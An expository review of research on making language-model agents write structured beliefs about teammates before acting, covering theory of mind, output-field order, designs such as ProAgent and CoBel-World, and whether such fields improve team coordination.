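# Asking language-model agents to state beliefs about their teammates: structured belief fields and whether they change behaviour

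## What is a belief field, and what would it mean for it to change behaviour?

A belief field is a required part of a language-model agent's output in which the agent states what it believes about other agents before giving its own action. The belief may be about a teammate's knowledge, goals or next action. People who build teams of such agents add the field because teammates that fail to anticipate one another waste effort. For example, two agents may fetch the same tool, or each may wait for the other to move. The builders hope that an agent that has just written down a prediction about its teammate will act on it.

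### Agents, teams and schemas

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and continues it. On its own it keeps no memory from one call to the next, and it cannot open a door or send a message. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. A language model becomes an agent when it is wrapped in ordinary code, which the textbook calls a harness. On each turn the harness writes the agent's observation (what it can see and what has happened so far) into the prompt, calls the model, extracts the action from the output and carries it out. The result goes into the next prompt.

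A team is several such agents working on one task, each with its own prompt and usually its own partial view. One prompt in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) lists the turn number, the state of the goal, the agent's position, the objects in sight and the messages from teammates, followed by an instruction to reply with exactly one JSON object. JSON is a plain-text format made of named fields, so a program can find the action without interpreting prose. An agent's schema is the ordered list of fields it must fill in, ending with the action. A belief field is an additional field in the schema, placed before the action.

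Suppose agents A and B search three rooms without talking. In each round, both pick a room at the same time, and a room they both search counts only once. A's schema has two fields, a belief about B and a room. A writes "B will take room 2" and then picks a room. If the prediction is right, searching room 2 would waste A's visit, while rooms 1 and 3 are equally good. Either of those two rooms is a best response, meaning an action that does best if the stated prediction about the others holds.

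### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict what others will do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and was correct in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff recognized that this did not settle whether Sarah attributed mental states to the actor. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or picking what she would have done herself, without any idea of what the actor knew.

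The false-belief test rules out some of those routes. An observer can predict what someone will do from the state of the world alone, unless that person's belief about it is false. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues retell, Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the green one. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. In the original 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The same situation can arise with the rooms. Suppose A has already seen that room 2 is empty and B has not. A will expect B to skip room 2 if it reasons from its own knowledge, but to enter it if it reasons from B's.

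Beliefs can be about other beliefs. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge, 2017) gives an example of each order. David thinks there is a newspaper on the table (zero-order). David thinks Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table (first-order). David thinks Jack believes that Jessica knows it (second-order). Children understand first-order false beliefs at about four and second-order ones between five and seven. For agents, a first-order belief is about what a teammate thinks or will do, such as "B will take room 2". A second-order belief is about what a teammate thinks about the agent itself or about a third party's beliefs, such as "B expects me to take room 1".

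The long-running disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind is partly about what the term means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates two meanings: that a model gives the answers people give, or that it computes them the way people do. The paper compares the first to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, which passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. A study of belief fields doesn't have to settle the disagreement, since it concerns what an agent writes and what it then does, but the robot example is a caution against inferring too much from a correct response. A correct sentence in the field is evidence of explicit theory of mind, which means saying correctly what another agent believes. Evidence of applied theory of mind, which means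 using that belief to predict or choose behaviour, has to come from the agent's actions.

### Why the order of the fields matters

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and compute each token's probability from the prompt and the tokens already written. If A states its belief about B first, it samples its room from P(room | prompt, belief). If A picks the room first, it samples the room from P(room | prompt) and then the belief from P(belief | prompt, room), so the stated belief can justify the choice but cannot have guided it. Stating the belief first makes it possible for the choice to depend on it, but the model may still give it no weight.

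In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer arithmetic problems before giving its reasoning. Its accuracy fell by up to 67% relative to the usual order, and was around 23% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines all positions in a text in parallel, accuracy fell by at most 14%. The argument from order therefore applies to models that generate text from left to right.

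Choosing a room may not need intermediate steps the way a sum does, though. Two other experiments are closer to that kind of choice. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and the JSON fields of an image task identical and swapped only the order of explanation and answer. For Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, putting the explanation first raised the score on one hard class of items from 52.1 to 79.2. When the same model had to choose which of two pictures a caption fitted, the change in order altered its answers without reliably improving them. Its score rose from 42.5% to 71.5% on one set of captions and fell from 82.5% to 55.5% on the matching set.

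Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play respondents in a housing survey, which has no right answers. When the models wrote a short reason before choosing, between 20.6% and 35.3% of their choices differed from matched runs that asked for the choice alone. When Gemma 3 12B wrote its reason after choosing, 1.4% of its choices differed. Every run was sampled randomly, so some choices could differ by chance, but the 1.4% figure makes it unlikely that chance caused most of the shift when Gemma gave its reason first.

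If adding a belief field changes an agent's behaviour, the cause may be the request for the field rather than the belief the agent writes in it, because the request is in the prompt and the prompt conditions everything that comes after it. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports that an instruction about the language of an explanation could affect which passages a model cited as evidence, and that the model cited largely the same passages whether it wrote the explanation first or last (an overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). Similarly, an agent that must fill in a belief about B after its action may still act differently from one whose prompt never mentions B's plans.

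The name of the field matters as well. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, used software that forces a model's output to fit a schema, and changed only one field's name, from "steps" to a full sentence asking for step-by-step work. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.27% to 89.08%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.50% to 48.45%. A field called "what B will do next" is therefore a kind of instruction, which the model receives before it writes any belief.

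### Reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their visible answer, and special markers separate the two. The trace has no set length or topic, and it ends before the JSON object begins. A belief field is ordinary output with a fixed place and subject, and the harness can read, log or replace it. A rationale that the prompt asks for is also ordinary output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) switched off the trace and had the model write its rationale this way.

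A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace before it fills in the belief field, even if that field is at the top of the schema. Agent A may have considered all three rooms in its trace and chosen room 1, and may then fill in the field with whatever belief suits that choice. The belief would then appear before the action in the output, even though A chose the action first.

Some evidence suggests that the decision can come even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. The probe predicted this with high confidence before the model began to answer, and in some cases before the first token of its reasoning trace. When they shifted the activations along the direction that encoded the decision, the model's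 behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often contained a rationalisation of the new choice.

Other results point the opposite way. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test that stops a model after each written step and asks for the answer at once. In trials that ended correctly, the model gave the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. The probe in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied at the end of the prompt, recovered the final answer at a rate of .178, where chance was .180. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A model has to work out the answer to a problem with several steps, whereas it can decide immediately whether to call a tool. Picking one of three rooms looks more like calling a tool, which is a reason not to assume that the belief field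 influences the choice.

Reasoning models may also respond less to the request alone. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of choices between gambles, asking for an explanation shifted the choices of conversational models, but the choices of more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable.

### Three questions about one sentence

A designer who adds the belief field to A's schema and reports that it works could mean three things. The first is that A now picks different rooms than it did without the field. The second is that the content of the field drives the choice, so a different sentence about B would have sent A elsewhere. The third is that the team finds more. Each of these can be true while another is false. Each number in the table is the room the agent picks in most rounds.

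| Case | A's room without the field | A's room after "B will take room 2" | A's room if someone changes the sentence to "B will take room 1" | B's room | Rooms searched, without and with the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Wrong guess | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Redundant field | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Ignored belief | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

In the nudge case the field alters A's choice and the team does better, yet the content is idle: A goes to room 1 even after reading that B is headed there. Perhaps any mention of a teammate is enough to push A out of its favourite room. A field about the weather might have done as well. (The choice of replacement sentence matters here. Had A gone to room 3 both times, the swap would have settled nothing, because room 3 is a best response to either sentence.)

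When A guesses wrong, it still acts on its stated belief, as the designer hoped, and would have acted on a different belief if it had stated one. But because the belief is false, A enters the room B has chosen, and the team finds less than it did without the field.

People tend to forget that a belief field can be redundant. A was already avoiding B, so requiring the field changes neither A's choice nor the result. Swapping the written sentence would still change A's action, but comparing A with and without the field would not detect this influence.

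In the last row, A predicts B correctly but still searches the same room. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) measures this kind of failure. It takes the decisions at which an agent's estimate of its teammate is correct and calculates the share in which the agent still picks or continues a stale, duplicate or non-complementary action.

How much the team can gain also depends on B. If B takes room *i* with probability *p_i*, then A's choice of room *i* gives the team 2 − *p_i* rooms on average. If B goes to room 2 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, the team averages 1.9 rooms when A chooses room 1 and 1.2 when A chooses room 2, so a good prediction helps a lot. If B picks at random, every choice yields about 1.67, and no belief about B can help, even if it is accurate and A follows it faithfully. Since the two agents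 cannot talk, A's field can affect the score only through A's choice of room. If the score rises while A's choices stay the same, the cause is luck or some change in B.

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority of werewolves tries to outlast the villagers. A separate program estimated each player's role and put the estimates into the agents' prompts, so the agents did not write these beliefs themselves. Over 200 paired games, the villagers' side won 39.0% of the time with the estimates and 20.5% without. Yet the agents' actions matched what the estimates recommended only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the villagers more than giving them to the villagers alone. The comparison is also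 weakened because the games without estimates kept a prompt built around beliefs but left the beliefs out, which may itself have hurt play. Gao and colleagues report the higher win rate as an association and leave its mechanism unresolved.

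## How have agents been made to state beliefs about their teammates?

In the Werewolf study, a separate program wrote the agents' beliefs. In designs for cooperative tasks, the language model usually writes its own, and the harness controls when it does so and which later prompts include the text. Four such designs appeared between 2023 and 2025. Their scores are out of date because newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, but researchers still use the designs. In August 2026, *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* evaluated a version of ProAgent, one of the four, in a cooking game about burritos.

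### Keeping a written record of the task

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) puts three agents in a text-based search-and-rescue game. The team has 30 rounds to defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. To defuse a bomb, the agents must apply coloured wire cutters in the right order, but each agent carries only two of the three colours. Each agent sees the room it is in, learns where its teammates are, and can send them messages.

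Each prompt contained the rules and only the last two rounds of history, so an agent that inspected a bomb early soon lost the result. Li and colleagues therefore gave each agent a belief state, a page of text under fixed headings. It listed the agent's role, the round and score, what the agent saw, where its teammates were, how the rooms connected, what it knew about each bomb, who held which tools and which actions were available. The researchers wrote the initial page, and the agent updated it after every observation, with no rules beyond the model's common sense. The updated page stayed in the history that the agent used to plan its actions. When Alpha inspected bomb 1, for example, it changed the entry for the bomb's colour sequence from unknown to red.

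With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the belief state cut the average time to finish from 28.3 rounds to 12.3 and raised the share of valid actions from 71.8% to 86.1%. Teams reached the full score of 90 with or without it. Each condition had only three trials, but the difference in rounds is far larger than the spread within either condition (2.6 and 2.0).

This comparison is not evidence that beliefs about teammates help, because the page contains almost none. It records where teammates are and what they carry, but not what they know or intend, which Li and colleagues suggest adding in future work. The page also adds memory beyond two rounds and puts a fresh copy of the map and the legal actions near the point where the agent chooses. Agents without the page tried to walk between unconnected rooms and went looking for bombs that the team had already defused, and either addition could fix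 these errors.

Li and colleagues also interrupted the game to ask agents about each other's knowledge, such as whether Charlie knew what was in room 5. With the belief state, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 80.1% on first-order questions and from 64.3% to 69.4% on second-order ones. So a record of the world improved what the agents said about each other. Annotators marked the answers by checking whether Charlie had been in the room, had seen the event or had received a message about it, and much of that depends on keeping track of who was where.

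### Predicting the teammate's next move

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that states what its teammate intends. The agent plays Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen, fill pots with ingredients and deliver soup. The players cannot talk. A language model controls one of them, and the other is either a different AI agent or a program trained to imitate human play.

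The prompt starts with the task, a list of skills, such as picking up an onion, and some worked examples. The harness then describes the current state of the kitchen in sentences. In a single response, the model writes an analysis of the scene, the skill it expects its teammate to use next and the skill it will use itself. In one illustration, the pot is empty and neither player is holding anything. The agent predicts that its teammate Bob will fetch a dish, and decides to fetch an onion.

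ProAgent checks the plan and the prediction separately. A verifier tests whether the agent can carry out its own plan in the current state. If not, the model works out which precondition failed and plans again. This catches an attempt to pick something up with full hands, but it would miss a plan based on a wrong prediction about Bob. ProAgent corrects the prediction after Bob acts. Zhang and colleagues first described two ways to do this, either overwriting the wrong prediction in memory with what Bob did or keeping it and adding a note. In the published version, the memory holds past predictions alongside actual behaviour, and both go into the next prompt. The agent can then see, for example, that it expected Bob to fetch a dish but Bob fetched an onion.

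Zhang and colleagues ran their ablation on one kitchen layout, Cramped Room, with three prompts. The agent scored 100 when it wrote only a plan, 184 when it wrote an analysis first, and 204 when it wrote an analysis and the teammate's intention. A soup is worth 20 points, so the agent delivered one more soup per game when it also wrote the teammate's intention. The article's main text doesn't name the model.

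Of the four ablations, this one comes closest to isolating a belief field, since the last two prompts differ in the line about the teammate. But it has no filler control, so an extra line of reasoning about anything relevant might have raised the score as much. It also has no measure of spread, and the gain isn't much larger than the differences between sets of games. The analysis-only prompt averaged 184 in the ablation, but 197.3 and 194.2 in the main experiments on the same layout, depending on the starting position.

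Zhang and colleagues ran ProAgent's main experiments with the analysis-only prompt. ProAgent beat five kinds of trained agent in all five layouts when it started as the first player, and in three of the five when it started as the second. These results are evidence for analysing the scene and verifying the plan, but they don't show whether stating the teammate's intention helps.

### Scoring rival hypotheses

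In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) had the agent write down hypotheses about the other player's strategy, which stay useful for longer than a prediction of the player's next action. The hypotheses were compared by how well they predicted the player's behaviour. The agent played games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments, including a cooking task and a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors in which players gather coloured resources and then duel.

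The belief module runs after each notable event, such as a duel or a delivered dish:

1. The system records what the other player did.
2. It compares this with what each hypothesis predicted, and adjusts the scores.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough score, the model writes a new one, with the best earlier ones in the prompt so that it can refine them.
4. The model predicts the other player's next behaviour, using the accepted hypothesis or, if there is none, each of the candidates.
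5. The model sets a high-level goal in light of the prediction or the hypothesis. A further call turns the goal into a short list of subgoals, and ordinary code turns those into moves.

The score *V* of a hypothesis starts at 0 and changes after each prediction by the rule *V* ← *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent accepts a hypothesis when *V* reaches 0.7. Suppose agent A in the three-room search is testing "B always takes room 1". Correct predictions raise the score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so A accepts the hypothesis after four in a row. If B then takes room 3, the score drops to 0.23, and A needs three more correct predictions to accept the hypothesis again. One wrong prediction suspends any accepted hypothesis, because it lowers even the maximum score of 1 to 0.4. The agent then plans from its newest hypothesis by default.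 These settings suit a partner who may change strategy, but they also suspend a correct hypothesis whenever a slightly erratic partner departs from it.

The scores also depend on information about what the other player did. In the cooking task, code labels the partner's actions and a model judges whether the prediction matched them. In the duels, the opponent's resources are hidden, so the model has to infer them from its own resources and the reward.

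Cross and colleagues ran their ablations on GPT-4 in the two-player duelling game, so the results concern beliefs about opponents, not teammates. Agents that used separate calls for the hypothesis and the plan consistently earned more reward than agents that used one call for everything. Scoring the hypotheses improved results further, with an average reward above 10 against each of the nine kinds of opponent. Another variant, which dropped the prompts about the opponent's mind, did badly against opponents that always made the same choice, but it also scored hypotheses by reward instead of by prediction, so it is unclear which change caused the poor results.

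The scoring result is the most suggestive evidence that the content of a belief matters, because scoring changes which belief the agent bases its plan on. But scoring also adds model calls and gives the agent a memory of its past guesses, either of which could explain the result. Rewards were near zero or negative before the agent accepted a hypothesis and high afterwards. This is also consistent with content mattering, but it would happen too if predictable opponents were easier to beat once the agent had seen a few rounds.

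For the cooking task there are only comparisons with other agents. The table gives average reward and standard error over five episodes.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628.3 ± 35.1 | 402.9 ± 70.1 | 292.6 ± 38.2 |
| Semi-skilled | 498.8 ± 78.2 | 455.6 ± 55.7 | 402.9 ± 65.0 |
| Never moves | 426.8 ± 42.5 | 292.6 ± 36.7 | 398.1 ± 33.6 |

PlanReAct writes a high-level plan but has no hypotheses about its partner. Cross and colleagues describe that as its only difference from Hypothetical Minds, but in the cooking task it also lacks the step in which Hypothetical Minds reviews its own failed actions. The last row suggests that this step mattered, because Hypothetical Minds leads PlanReAct by 134 points even with a partner who stands still and gives it very little to predict. Reflexion does review its failures, and Hypothetical Minds' lead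 over it shrinks from 336 points with a skilled partner to 29 with a motionless one, as we would expect if modelling the partner helps. But Reflexion has no high-level plan, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling the partner either.

### Symbolic beliefs and Bayesian-style updates

In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a small formal language. In their system, CoBel-World, two agents, Alice and Bob, do household tasks or carry objects to a destination in simulated homes, and can message each other. A statement about the world links an object to a place, a holder or a property. Alice's own belief takes the form "Alice BELIEVE apple IN kitchen". Her belief about Bob's belief nests one statement in another, as in "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN kitchen". Before the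 task starts, Alice proposes the kinds of statement the task needs, Bob criticises the list and Alice revises it.

During the task, the model rewrites Alice's beliefs about the world from what she sees and from Bob's messages, and her beliefs about Bob's knowledge from the messages alone. One prompt then asks for Alice's best plan, and another, written in the first person as if by Bob, asks for the three plans Bob is most likely to follow. The model compares the plans and looks for serious conflicts, such as both agents intending to explore the living room, or for important facts that only one of them has. If it finds neither, Alice carries on. If it finds either, she sends a message with the missing facts and her plan, and a replanning prompt lets her choose a new plan that avoids Bob's.

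Wang and colleagues call this a Bayesian-style update. A real Bayesian filter assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to every possible state *s* of the world. It first predicts how the state will change, by summing over the states the world might have been in:

*b̄*(*s′*) = Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

Here *T* is the chance that the agents' joint action *a* turns *s* into *s′*. The filter then weighs each new state by how well it explains the latest observation *o*:

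*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) *b̄*(*s′*)

CoBel-World alternates between predicting and updating beliefs. A language model does both steps by rewriting a list of statements, without calculating probabilities. Each statement is either on the list or left off, so the model can't record partial confidence in it. In one logged failure, an agent named Alice wrote that she would keep exploring the office and carry objects to the bed, and the model recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office.

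In the ablation with GPT-4o on the household tasks, the full system needed 52 steps on average, compared with 55 when the beliefs were free text and 68 without the belief updates and predictions. The three-step difference between the full system and the free-text version is small. In the main experiment, the full system's average had a standard deviation of about 1.6 steps over three runs, but no standard deviation is reported for the ablation.

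Wang and colleagues describe the module they removed as updating beliefs, predicting the teammate's plan and deciding when to send a message, so the jump to 68 steps isn't strong evidence for stating beliefs about a teammate. Without the module, CoBel-World did worse than CoELA, an older system with no belief module, which needed 60.5 steps in the same setting. This suggests that the removal broke something besides the beliefs.

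In one of the failure logs, the model noted that Alice had last seen Bob in an unexplored office, but then sent Alice to that office, where she duplicated Bob's work. The model may have failed to use this belief partly because of the prompt design. The prompt used to choose Alice's individual actions contains her own plan and state but not Bob's predicted plan, which appears only in the prompts for comparing plans and replanning.

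None of the four papers changed a stated belief while holding everything else fixed. Their ablations therefore test whether a set of added components improves the result, but do not show whether the agents acted on the beliefs they had written.

### A four-field template

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, who also re-tested ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in teams of similar agents, reduce the theory-of-mind approach to a schema with four fields. The model fills them in during a single call. It describes the state, corrects its belief about the others, predicts their next actions and gives its best response. In symbols, with *π* for the model, *o* for the observation and *r* for the agent's publicly known role:

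- belief ~ *π*( · | *o*, *r*, past actions and past predictions)
- prediction ~ *π*( · | *o*, *r*, belief)
- action ~ *π*( · | *o*, *r*, prediction)

The table shows how agent A might fill in the fields over two rounds of the three-room search. After each round, A learns which room B searched.

| Field | Purpose | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Set out the facts | "Three rooms. No earlier rounds." | "B and I both searched room 1, so it counted once." |
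| Belief | Explain the teammate's behaviour, corrected by what it did | "B will probably start in the middle." | "I predicted room 2 and B took room 1. B may prefer the lowest number." |
| Prediction | Name the teammate's next action | Room 2 | Room 1 |
| Action | Respond to the prediction | Room 1 | Room 3 |

A's action in round 1 was a best response to its prediction, and the team still lost a room, because the prediction was wrong. Before round 2 the harness adds two facts to the prompt: A predicted room 2, and B took room 1. A then revises its explanation and moves to room 3. (Room 2 would have been just as good a response.)

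The corrected belief in round 2 mixes a fact with a guess. B did take room 1, but a preference for low numbers is only one possible reason. B might be choosing at random, or might have avoided room 2 because it expected A to take it. A sensible design has the harness write the fact, so that the model cannot misremember its own prediction, and leaves the explanation to the model.

The third line is also stricter than the software, because it lets the action depend on the belief only through the prediction. In a single call, the model can use the belief text directly when it writes the action, since that text is already in its context. To enforce the third line, the harness would have to request the action in a new call and leave the belief out of the prompt.

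### The choices a designer has to make

The template settles several questions that the earlier designs answered differently.

| Design | Form | Subject | Certainty | Old beliefs | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Text under fixed headings | The task, including teammates' positions and tools | One version of the facts | The agent edits the same page | Unspecified |
| ProAgent | Free analysis, then a named skill | Teammate's next skill | One guess | Stored with actual behaviour | Same |
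| Hypothetical Minds | Free text | Other player's strategy | Several scored hypotheses | Kept while their scores are among the best | Separate |
| CoBel-World | Symbolic statements | The world, and the teammate's knowledge and plans | Statements without probabilities | Updated from new evidence | Separate |
| Four-field template | Free belief, then a named action | Teammate | One guess | Corrected against past predictions | Same |

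Free-text fields let an agent express things the designer did not foresee, such as "B is stuck behind the door and waiting for me to move". Fixed values are easier to check. If the prediction has to be 1, 2 or 3, a few lines of code can measure its accuracy and test whether the action was a best response. The template has both advantages because it takes the belief as free text and limits the prediction to fixed values. CoBel-World's result of 52 steps against 55 is weak evidence that structure also helps the model itself.

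*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) studies belief graphs, which map what each player knows, in the cooperative card game Hanabi. It raises a question that applies to any structured belief, which is why the structure helps. The graph might supply information that the model lacks, in which case better models will make it unnecessary. It might also help because a program can use it to simulate how beliefs will change and search for the action with the best consequences, a benefit that would last as models improve. CoBel-World gets little of this second benefit because the language model reads and rewrites the symbols itself. Models may also ignore the result of the calculation. In a test with a sample of 20, models that were partly competent at a task saw the graph's recommended action but were free to choose another, and they overrode correct recommendations 90% of the time.

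**Beliefs about the world or about minds.** Beliefs about the world are easier to check than beliefs about minds, and they make up for a short memory, which is most of what the search-and-rescue agents needed. They are also needed to form beliefs about minds, since A cannot judge whether B will skip room 2 without tracking whether B has been there. A separate field for B's knowledge becomes worthwhile when B knows different things from A, as in the false-belief test, but it can miss things B knows if it is updated from incomplete evidence. CoBel-World updates it only from messages, so if Alice watches Bob walk into an empty room and neither mentions it, the update cannot record that Bob knows the room is empty.

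Adding second-order beliefs does not always help, because the right depth of reasoning depends on how the teammate reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that teams coordinated better when their members reasoned to compatible depths. In one of its examples, two agents fail to coordinate, and each then expects the other to change its choice, so both keep their own choices and fail again.

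An agent can state its belief as a single guess or as probabilities. A single guess is simple to score and follow, but it omits how likely the other options are. Suppose B takes room 1 with probability 0.5, room 2 with 0.4 and room 3 with 0.1. The best single guess is room 1, which gives A no reason to prefer room 2 or room 3. If A chooses room *i*, the team covers 2 − *p_i* rooms on average, so room 2 is worth 1.6 and room 3 is worth 1.9. Tossing a coin between them averages 1.75. Given the probabilities, A can choose room 3 every time and average 1.9.

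The gain depends on the numbers being roughly right, and a language model can write "0.4" without having calculated anything. Hypothetical Minds computes its scores from the record of predictions instead of asking the model for them. These scores are not probabilities, since several hypotheses can score above 0.7 at once. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* distinguishes a numeric belief that serves as a control signal from one that only appears in the planner's prompt. Code can act directly on a control signal, for instance by requiring a new plan, even if the model would not have used the number.

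An agent can either rewrite its beliefs about a teammate each turn or keep them. Rewriting frees it from old mistakes, but it may forget why it changed its mind, and its account of the teammate can swing with the latest move. If it keeps its beliefs, both evidence and errors accumulate. The best evidence comes from Cross and colleagues, who varied how many old hypotheses the agent kept under test. Keeping any at all gave the largest improvement, while keeping more than three added little and keeping more than five may have done harm. Keeping old hypotheses was less risky in their system because it scored each one and dropped those that predicted badly. Storing each prediction beside what the teammate actually did, as ProAgent does, is a simpler safeguard.

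An agent can state its beliefs in the same model call that chooses its action or in a separate one. A single call is cheaper, sometimes considerably, and keeps everything in the model's context when it chooses. At default settings, the belief module in Hypothetical Minds makes eight model calls per event until the agent accepts a hypothesis, and two afterwards. An episode of the duelling game with GPT-4 cost about $10 for Hypothetical Minds, compared with $4 for PlanReAct.

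Separate calls let the harness check the belief against the log, correct it, or pass on only the prediction before the model chooses an action. Agents using separate calls earned more in the duelling game, but the calls also gave the model more room to reason, which could account for the difference. Information also gets lost between calls. In Hypothetical Minds, a belief affects a move only after it has been translated into a goal and then into subgoals, and in CoBel-World the predicted plan never reaches the prompt that selects the action.

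Separate calls may also help with reasoning models, which can otherwise choose an action in the reasoning trace before they fill in the belief field. If the first call is only for the belief, the model has less reason to choose an action at that point. But the second call, for the action, produces a new reasoning trace, in which the model can form another prediction about B and act on that instead.

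## Do teams coordinate better when agents are told to reason about each other?

The designs in the previous section combined beliefs about teammates with extra memory, planning or model calls. Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of asking agents to reason about each other, by running the same team with and without an instruction or module for doing so. The instruction or module often changes how a team plays, but the evidence that it makes the team more successful is much weaker, and some teams did worse with it.

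### A guessing game without communication

The largest of these experiments is in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

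On the paper's project page, Riedl (2026) uses a target of 55 to show why the task is hard. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that react to the feedback in the same way will alternate between these sums. To reach 55, they need to guess different numbers, for example five 5s and five 6s.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, all with the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1:

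- **Plain:** The prompt explains the game, lists the agent's past guesses and recommends binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona:** The prompt also describes a character for the agent to play, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona plus theory of mind:** The prompt also tells the agent to think step by step, as a secondary approach, about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust its own guess to complement the group.

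The third condition adds an instruction rather than a belief field. Agents reasoned in free text and ended with a guess, and the harness neither required nor checked predictions about other agents. Some agents made predictions anyway. One that guessed 9 expected its "compañeros" (teammates) to guess 8 and 10 if they were clever.

The instruction also asks for several things at once. Thinking step by step may help with any problem, and an agent can try to complement the group without predicting what anyone will do. The experiment had no filler control and did not test the instruction without personas, so it cannot separate these effects.

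### What synergy means

To find out whether the groups were coordinating, Riedl measured how the agents' guesses related to what happened next. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the idea behind the measures. The information that two agents' guesses *X₁* and *X₂* give about an outcome *Y* has four parts:

*I*(*X₁*, *X₂*; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X₁* + unique to *X₂* + synergistic

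Information is redundant if it is available from either agent, unique if it is available from only one of them, and synergistic if it is available only from the two together. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and *Y* is whether the results differ. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict *Y*, but seeing both determines it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic. If *Y* is instead the result of a single coin that both people have seen, either person can tell you the answer, so the bit is redundant.

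In the guessing game, *Y* is what a pair of agents, or the whole group, does in the next round. Synergy means that part of *Y* can be predicted only from how the agents' guesses combine. It could arise when some members guess high and others guess low to compensate. Other patterns could also produce it, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data.

### The groups changed, but their success rate did not

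With the theory-of-mind instruction, the current guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), which they did not do in the other two conditions. Agents in some groups also differed consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and adding the instruction increased the number further.

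It is less clear that synergy increased. In the main analysis of pairs, synergy was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of groups with the instruction. But in a stricter analysis, which subtracted the behaviour expected from agents that only do binary search, synergy was significant only in the groups with the instruction (*p* = 0.025). On the project page, Riedl says two measures of emergence were higher with the instruction, but the paper's main results do not support that.

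Success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Riedl also tested whether the instruction had raised success indirectly, by increasing synergy in the first ten rounds. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, or about three more successes per 100 groups, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.07 (*p* = 0.053). Riedl calls this effect significant in the appendix but marginal in the main text, and "marginal" is correct. The estimate also assumes that nothing else made groups both more synergistic and more successful, which the experiment could not ensure because it could not randomise synergy.

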